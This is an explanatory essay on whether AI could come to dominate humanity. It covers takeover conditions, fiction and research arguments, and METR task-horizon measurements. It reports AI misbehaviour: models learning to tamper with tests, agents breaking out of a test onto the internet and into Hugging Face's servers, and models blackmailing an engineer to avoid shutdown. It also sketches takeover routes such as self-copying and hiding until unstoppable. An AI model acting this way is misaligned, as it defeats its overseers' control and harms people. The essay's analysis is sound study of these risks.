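# Could AI come to dominate humanity? The gap between narrow AI and superintelligence

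## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

The claim that artificial intelligence will come to dominate humanity is a prediction that power will at some point pass from people to computer systems, which will then decide the matters that people care about. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were both writing about the social effects of intelligent machines in 1950. For most of the time since, machines with human-level general intelligence were a subject for speculation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, that many of the largest AI organisations now treat such a machine as a concrete goal for the next decade.

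The best-known case for taking the prediction seriously comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In an earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) argued that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth. If so, something with a much better mind might come to dominate us. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom AI Myths quotes in *Superintelligence is coming soon*, rejects the inference. He argues that exceptionally intelligent people do not in practice gain exceptional control over their surroundings, and that most human problem-solving ability comes from shared tools, so a better brain alone would achieve little. Bostrom's reply, which Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, is that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is probably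 small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, we can learn little from differences among people about what happens far outside the human range.

### Three meanings of domination

Domination here means that AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens on matters people care about, and that people cannot reverse this. The term covers several quite different futures.

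One form of domination is a takeover, in which AI systems quickly seize control against human will. A system might copy itself to computers its owners do not know about, get hold of money and infrastructure, and act before anyone can switch it off.

In gradual disempowerment, firms, governments and households hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until people's work, votes and spending no longer have much influence over society. This process has no single moment of takeover and doesn't require any AI to rebel.

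A few people could also rule through AI. A government, a company's leadership or an army faction could use obedient systems for work that rulers have always needed other people to do, such as policing, fighting and keeping records. Strictly, this falls outside the definition, because some people would still make the decisions. It belongs in the discussion because everyone outside the ruling group would lose roughly what they would lose in a takeover.

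Dependence on technology is a weaker condition than any of these. A modern city could hardly get through a week without electricity, yet nobody thinks the power grid rules it, because people choose what the grid is for, repair it, and could replace it with enough effort. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar distinction in its table of risks. It lists over-reliance and loss of skill where a person fully controls the task and uses AI as a tool. It lists the concentration of power and misalignment, which means a system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend, only for fully autonomous AI. The border is not sharp, though, and dependence begins to look like gradual disempowerment when people could no longer take the decision back without losses they would find unacceptable.

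### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs well at one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or predicting protein shapes. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches skilled people across most kinds of mental work.

Others define AGI very differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues set the bar lower, at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A claim that AGI is here, or decades away, therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term.

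Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms humans at mental work in "virtually all domains of interest". AI Myths points out that a pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic, so without the requirement of breadth, a calculator would count as superintelligent.

Bostrom describes three forms that such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example, in a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a software copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. (Five hours at that speed come to 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years without a break.)

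A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. An example would be a million copies of a model as able as a good chemist, each examining a different candidate drug and sharing every result with the others. It works best on jobs that can be split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives finding one fact on the internet as a counterexample. A person sped up tenfold needs a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

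A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no faster than a person. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to prove a theorem in algebra, and a quality superintelligence might likewise prove theorems that no mathematician could follow, however long they tried. The possibility of this form is also the hardest to establish in advance. Brundage quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that exponentially growing complexity might be a barrier for machines and humans alike, which could also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Bostrom's argument does not depend on this form coming first, because he thinks any of the three forms could eventually build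 the other two.

A word such as "superhuman" conflates how well a system performs with how wide a range of tasks it can do. Morris and colleagues separate the two in a grid, with levels of performance down the side and narrow or general scope across the top. The examples are theirs, and their placements of general systems date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
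|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
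| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet; this cell is superintelligence |

From the Competent level up, a system is compared with adults who have the skill in question, so its English is compared with that of fluent writers. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so it can be superhuman at some tasks and still rate only as Emerging overall. The 2023 placements are out of date, but performance is still uneven. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI.

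Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count in their grid, what share of them a system must master, or what test would settle its rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), object that the grid's two columns make generality all-or-nothing (summarised in *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This scale fits today's models better, because most of them are far too broad for the grid's left column.

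Stockfish, the chess engine in the bottom row, shows why the columns matter. It examines enormous numbers of possible continuations, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks a move. No human can beat it. It has an aim opposed to its opponent's, but only in the thin sense that it plays to win. It takes in a chess position and puts out a move, and nothing in its calculations corresponds to a bank account, a power switch or a person. Making it ten times stronger would improve its chess but give it no more influence over anything else. Narrow systems can still do damage, though Morris and colleagues expect the risks to come mostly from what people do with them.

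Even the bottom-right cell may be too low a bar for domination, because it only requires outperforming each individual human, while a takeover would set AI systems against organised groups of people. Genewein and colleagues therefore require a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must also do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit keeps the experts from using AI. In a real contest people would have AI tools, so even a system that cleared this bar would not be guaranteed to win. Genewein and colleagues also stress that physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence.

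### How an agent is made and run

Stockfish only plays chess, but an agent can act on much more of the world. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model. To make one, developers first train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of a word in passages from books, websites and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text, and doing that well takes grammar, many facts and some reasoning. Up to 2024, chatbots improved largely because of bigger models and more data, according to *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024).

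A model that predicts text well still needs further training to do tasks well, so developers next apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task whose result a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass certain tests. The training algorithm then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. Developers also score answers for helpfulness and safety, using the judgements of people or of other models. Developers choose what earns a high score but do not program the model's aims directly, so the model ends up with whatever tendencies earned high scores. If a model can get full marks by tampering with the tests, training will make it more likely to tamper.

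On its own, the model only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers connect it to an ordinary program that sends it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the longer text to write the next command. An agent repairing faulty software might read the error message, search the files, change a line, run the tests, find that one still fails and try again. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or money. Runs can be long; Genewein and colleagues mention one that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks.

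Because a model is a file, its operator can run thousands of copies at once, pause them, or restore an earlier version. The effects those copies can have depend on their tools and permissions; an agent without access to email cannot send any. But permissions, like other security measures, can fail. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described how its own agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

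### What a takeover would require

For a superintelligence to take over, four things would all have to be true:

1. AI systems surpass people across a broad range of abilities, including planning, persuasion and technical work.
2. Their aims conflict with ours, so that they would use those abilities against us.
3. They have, or can get, the means to turn ability into control, such as computers, money, machinery or people who act for them.
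4. People fail to stop them in time, because they notice too late or cannot agree to act.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, has a list that overlaps with this one. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, people could lose control if AI systems became able to, among other things, evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Computer Weekly reported that, in the experts' judgement, AI systems could not yet cause such a loss of control and the evidence did not show when they might. The experts published this judgement in February 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

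Since every condition has to hold, the probability of a takeover is a product:

P(takeover) = P(ability) × P(conflict, given ability) × P(means, given both) × P(no one stops it, given all three)

If each factor were 50%, the result would be about 6%. If each were 90%, it would be about 66%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that moderate disagreements about the separate steps can change the result greatly. The later factors also depend on the first condition, because a system far more able than people would acquire the means to dominate more easily and be harder to defeat. Someone who expects such a system should therefore give the later factors higher probabilities than someone who expects AI to pass human level only slightly.

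How autonomous an AI system becomes also depends on human choices. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes autonomy possible but not inevitable, since people could build a very capable system and choose not to let it act unsupervised. Salim adds that people can still have a high degree of control over a highly automated system.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help more with the next ones, is deliberately left off the list. It could bring superintelligence sooner and shorten the time people have to react. But Genewein and colleagues count it as only one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which may run in parallel. The others are scaling up existing methods, finding new methods, and joining many AI systems into a collective.

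The first of those other routes is already under way. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these increase what Genewein and colleagues call effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would increase it by a factor of ten billion. Genewein and colleagues are very uncertain about each rate, and nobody knows how much more capable the extra computing would make AI. Still, expecting self-improvement to stall is not enough to rule out superintelligence.

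The other two meanings of domination need fewer conditions. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI does most work well and cheaply enough for institutions to prefer it, and that people cannot win back the influence they lose. It does not require superintelligence, hostile aims or a seizure of power. Morris and colleagues expect job displacement to become a serious risk at their Expert level, two levels below superintelligence. Rule by a few people through AI needs capable systems, a group willing to use them against everyone else, and too little resistance. It does not need misalignment, since such a group would look for a system that faithfully does what its owners want. An outcome with fewer conditions is not necessarily more likely, because one improbable condition can reduce its likelihood more than several probable ones. But since neither outcome requires superintelligence, even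 a sound argument against superintelligence would not rule them out.

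## Machine takeovers in fiction and in the serious argument

Writers imagined rule by machines decades before anyone built an electronic computer, and films later made the idea famous. The films are a poor guide to what researchers argue. They add hatred, robot armies and a final battle, which the argument doesn't depend on, and they usually skip the hard question of how a machine would gain power over people. In most of the famous stories, people have already given the machine power, so it hardly has to fight for it.

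### Where the machines in the stories get their power

The English author Samuel Butler suggested that machines might succeed us in an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which influenced him greatly, as Taylor and Dorin recount in a history of such ideas. Butler developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country, through an invented treatise on machines. Its fictional author argues that machines are evolving much faster than animals or plants, so they could become conscious even though they are not today. In his account, their power comes from human dependence rather than weapons. People already spend their working lives feeding and mending machines, and humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more. The people of Erewhon find this so convincing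 that they destroy nearly every machine invented in the previous three centuries.

Dependence is also the source of power in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), where one vast Machine supplies air, food and conversation to people who live alone in underground rooms. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots' power comes from their numbers and weapons as well. A factory sells these workers of artificial flesh in huge quantities, they take over almost all labour, and governments arm them to fight wars. By the time they revolt, they outnumber people. They spare one man because he works with his hands as they do.

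In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers plan the world economy, and they have power because officials follow their advice. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, a computer controls the American nuclear missiles, and its builders have sealed it off so that nobody can tamper with it or switch it off. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make both governments obey. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) runs a spaceship, including its doors and the sleeping crew's life support. Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984) runs a defence network and starts a nuclear war. *The Matrix* (1999) begins long after the machines have won. They keep people in pods as a source of energy and feed them a simulated world.

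In a plot where the government connects a computer to its missiles, the third condition for a takeover, the means to turn ability into control, is assumed, with no account of how a system would get those means. But people in these stories have plausible reasons for the handovers. The builders of Colossus want to remove human error from decisions about nuclear war, and Čapek's factory sells robots because they are cheap.

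### Turing and Wiener made the claim outside fiction

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the possibility of machines taking control on BBC radio in May 1951. His talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), started from the fact that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and the right program it can imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is a kind of machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain. Turing admitted that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions and that nobody yet knew how to write the program. But he said a thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" People might stay in control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but they would still feel humbled as a species. He thought the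 danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Turing also answered the common reassurance that a computer can do only what we order it to do. He agreed, but pointed out that we can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as we can plant a seed without understanding germination. In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

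These talks give a reason to expect great ability, but very little reason to expect a conflict. Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason to expect one. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from programs that played checkers. After each batch of games, a program changed the weight it gave to features of a position, such as the number of pieces, to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a machine can go beyond its designer's understanding, and that it works so fast that its designer may understand what it is doing only after the damage is done.

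Speed is dangerous when the machine has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. He compared this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine could win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

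This is close to how researchers now explain misalignment. A model that learns to tamper with its tests is pursuing an imitation of the purpose its developers intended. (In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added another part of the modern argument when he suggested that an intelligent machine could design better ones.) But Wiener's examples fall well short of a takeover. The owner of the bottle factory could stop the machine if he looked into the warehouse in time, and the example gives the machine no reason to prevent him. That reason comes from a later argument about instrumental goals, which are things worth having for almost any purpose, such as staying switched on.

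Turing's and Wiener's reasons don't depend on fiction, though sceptics sometimes dismiss the whole claim as science fiction. Both men cited Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*, and Wiener also drew on fairy tales, but his point about war games, for example, doesn't rely on any of these stories.

### What the films add

| Common feature | Example from the films | What the research argument assumes |
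|---|---|---|
| Hatred | Agent Smith, a program in *The Matrix*, finds people disgusting | Aims that conflict with ours; indifference to people is enough |
| Sudden awakening | Skynet becomes self-aware at a particular minute, in the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator* | Growing ability, perhaps very fast, with no moment of waking up |
| Consciousness | HAL says that it is afraid as an astronaut shuts it down | A system that chooses actions for their expected results, whether or not it feels anything |
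| Humanoid bodies | The Terminator looks like a muscular man | Access to computers and money, and to people or machines that can act in the physical world |
| A war that people can win | A human resistance defeats Skynet | A system able enough to avoid an open fight until people can no longer stop it |

An AI system whose aims conflict with people's can do them as much harm as one that hates them. A builder may drain a marsh without having anything against the frogs that live there. Similarly, a system whose goals required land and electricity could leave people without either.

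Consciousness is unnecessary for a similar reason. Stockfish presumably feels nothing, yet it still wins at chess. Safety depends on whether a system keeps finding actions that lead to a certain result, including when people try to stop it. This is true even though something without an inner life may not really want anything, in which case talk of its aims is only a figure of speech. Whether an AI system could suffer is an important but separate question.

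The argument also doesn't require a machine to suddenly awaken. Training makes many small changes to a model, and no single change has to turn an obedient model into a rebellious one. Developers could still be surprised, because a model may acquire an ability before anyone tests for it.

The serious argument that AI could take over does not depend on the humanoid robots of fiction, but anyone making it still has to explain how software would control the physical world. Software can do a good deal of harm without a body, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. But computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an AI system would need people to work for it, willingly or not, until robots could replace them.

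A system that planned well would have little reason to start a war it expected to lose. A weaker or more reckless system might try too early, and people would then probably defeat it. On this argument, an uprising could fail as Skynet's does, but not every attempt would have to go that way.

Storytelling explains many of these additions. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 review of how English-speaking countries imagine AI, points out that film and television need bodies on screen and that audiences enjoy conflict. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools. The Society's announcement of the review, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat from Japan.

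### Stories that come closer

HAL murders members of the crew without hating them. The film only hints at its motive, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name and year explains it. HAL's designers built it to report information accurately, and the mission's planners then ordered it to hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. Each instruction makes sense alone, but HAL cannot follow both. It begins making mistakes, and the astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL, which also has orders to complete the mission alone in an emergency, then starts killing the crew. The conflict comes from the instructions, as in Wiener's examples, and disconnection threatens the mission as well as HAL. Clarke gives HAL something like a guilty conscience, but a real system could behave this way without one. HAL loses when the surviving astronaut reaches its memory banks and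 shuts it down by hand.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Machines plan the world economy, which runs well apart from a few small failures, such as a delayed canal and a slight surplus of steel. The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these failures on purpose, to take influence away from members of a group that opposes them. Asimov's robots must never harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing, and the Machines apply this rule to humanity as a whole. They conclude that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves first, while doing as little damage to their opponents as they can. In the story, a system with a kind purpose resists removal because it could not serve that purpose once it was gone.

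The Machines fully dominate humanity, yet hardly anyone suffers. When the world's political leader protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces and wars had always decided. Her answer overlooks that people could at least argue about those forces and sometimes change them, whereas nobody in the story can vote the Machines out. But the story does separate the question of who decides from whether the decisions are good, which most films treat as the same question.

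In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine may have no aims at all. People have given up travel, physical work and finally each other's company because the Machine always offers something easier. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it begins to fail, so does the equipment that repairs it, and people get used to each new discomfort until the Machine stops and they die. Their long decline resembles gradual disempowerment because refusing the next convenience never seems worth the trouble. But Forster's people die because the Machine breaks down, while researchers worry that people could permanently lose their influence even as the machines work well.

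### What the stories do to public opinion

The evidence that films have taught people to fear AI is fairly thin. The Royal Society's review drew on informed opinions rather than measurements, gathered at four workshops in 2017 and 2018 from more than 150 participants in research, journalism, politics and the arts. The participants worried that false fears could draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and lead to bad regulation. They also noted that many British news outlets illustrate stories about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. Some participants saw a benefit in frightening stories, because they thought that fear of nuclear power had helped to make its engineers careful about safety.

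*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Respondents saw eight statements about what AI might do. One was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44% had heard this idea before, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. Another statement, that people might become over-reliant on machines that replace them in work and social life, was familiar to more people (55%), worried more of them (51%) and seemed likely to more of them (35%). The fear of dependence in Forster's story was therefore somewhat more common than the fear of takeover in *The Terminator*.

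The survey cannot show where these worries came from. A quarter of the 622 people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which may reflect films. But only 14 mentioned any work of fiction, which Cave and colleagues considered too few to support a conclusion. Someone could also agree that computers may become more powerful than humans without expecting an uprising, for example because computers already make decisions about loans and job applications.

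### Whether stories about hostile AI make models behave worse

Stories may also influence AI itself. Language models learn to continue text that includes many stories about AI systems that lie and refuse to be switched off. When developers tell a model that it is an AI assistant, it might act the way those characters usually do. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about characters such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well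 for the other. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding a shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered | Harmful choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
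| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while bad examples had a small effect that did not. The model trained on extra bad examples scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing. After further training to turn it into a chatbot, it made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, though the harm persisted in some versions of the experiment where the bad examples came near the end of the initial training.

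The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The invented documents included research papers and news articles as well as stories, and the removed text included much ordinary writing about AI. The models were also small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made a stronger claim about its own systems. In tests published in 2025, models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a made-up scenario to avoid being shut down. According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic later said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI "as evil and interested in self-preservation". The company's more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes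 the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly ever covered a model using tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, without suitable training, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on its training text, most likely science fiction. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

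They also trained an experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work whatever the cause. Training that involved no fiction about AI was also effective. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. A direct test of the fiction hypothesis would compare two otherwise identical models, one of them trained without any stories about hostile AI.

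Even if Anthropic is right that a model blackmails someone because it is imitating a villain, the blackmail is still real. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If imitation is the main problem, better training text should remove most of it, and the results so far are encouraging. But if a capable system would resist shutdown simply because it cannot reach its goal once it is off, as Asimov's Machines reasoned, better training text will not be enough.

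## From single-task systems to general ones

A takeover would need AI systems with a broad range of abilities, and for most of the field's history even the strongest systems could do only one thing. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could not have played checkers. *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, in Scientific American, describes headlines from the time about whether computers could now outthink people.

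### Why Deep Blue and AlphaGo could do nothing else

Deep Blue's strength came from examining up to 200 million chess positions a second. Its builders put the rules of chess, and much of the method for scoring a position, into hundreds of custom chips. Grandmasters helped them decide how much a safe king or a well-placed rook should count. None of this would help with another problem, because all the knowledge in the machine was about chess.

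AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Unlike Deep Blue, it had learned most of its skill. Its developers trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, improved it by having it play against itself, and trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. But AlphaGo could only take in a grid of 19 by 19 points and choose among those points, so it could not be given any other kind of problem. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used a single general method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the resulting systems were still narrow. The developers trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

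### Why a text predictor can do many things

A language model can attempt far more than a single-task system, because its input and output are both text, and people have written down nearly every kind of mental work. Learning to predict text exercises many skills at once. The model has to use an English original to predict its French translation, and it has to do the sum to predict the last line of a calculation. It uses the same adjustable numbers for every passage, so it can learn a skill that is useful in several fields, such as keeping track of what a pronoun refers to, and apply it in all of them. This is the usual explanation, but nobody can yet trace in detail how a large model does most of what it does.

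Users of a general language model can choose a task by describing it. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could often translate a sentence or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. The early models could attempt many tasks, but their results were mediocre. A chatbot can play some chess because its training text includes records of games, but Stockfish, a specialized chess program, would beat it easily.

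Agents were particularly weak at long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post from a non-profit that tests AI models, observed that agents often had the skill for each single step but failed to string many steps together. The chance of a mistake grows with each added step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time.

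Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks helped with this, because it rewards a model for reaching a correct result at the end of a long attempt. It also produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls them a breakthrough because they can use more computing productively on a hard problem. Tools let an agent test and correct its work, so one wrong step no longer makes the whole task fail.

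These gains are uneven. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review).

### How METR measures a time horizon

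The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research paper behind the post, introduced. It expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. The method has four steps:

1. People with the relevant expertise do each task in a set, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
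3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

Here is an invented example with 36 tasks, nine of each length.

| Time skilled people need | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model solves, out of 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The curve has the form

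P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and h = 2 hours, the curve gives 8/9 at 15 minutes, 6/9 at one hour, 3/9 at four hours and 1/9 at sixteen, which matches the invented results exactly. (Real results scatter around the curve.) The 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although no task in the set took two hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

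The two hours are how long the tasks take people. The model might finish in five minutes, and the method doesn't imply that it can work alone for two hours on whatever task it is given. The result also applies only to tasks like those in the set.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
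| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Anthropic gives the value for Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May. The values are inexact because they depend on the set of tasks and the statistical method. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from early January, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's revised set of tasks gave half an hour more later that month. In March METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

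None of this affects the overall trend much. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold, or about eight doublings, in three years. METR's January table put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. Over a year, a doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17, while a doubling every four months multiplies it by eight, so the choice of estimate matters for extrapolation.

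METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. In the invented example, if a better model solved nine, nine, eight and seven tasks in the four groups, its curve would cross 50% beyond the longest task, where there are no results to fix its position. One more failure among the 16-hour tasks could then change the estimate a lot.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, also reports that progress is getting harder to measure. The researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another,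 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What the horizon leaves out

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's original tasks covered only programming and AI research. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could do or how likely a takeover is. Even within programming, the tasks may be too tidy. METR's researchers had rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that most test tasks lack. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that none of the models compared at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are now old, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the objection to the choice of tasks still applies.

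Better evidence now comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that the METR chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving.

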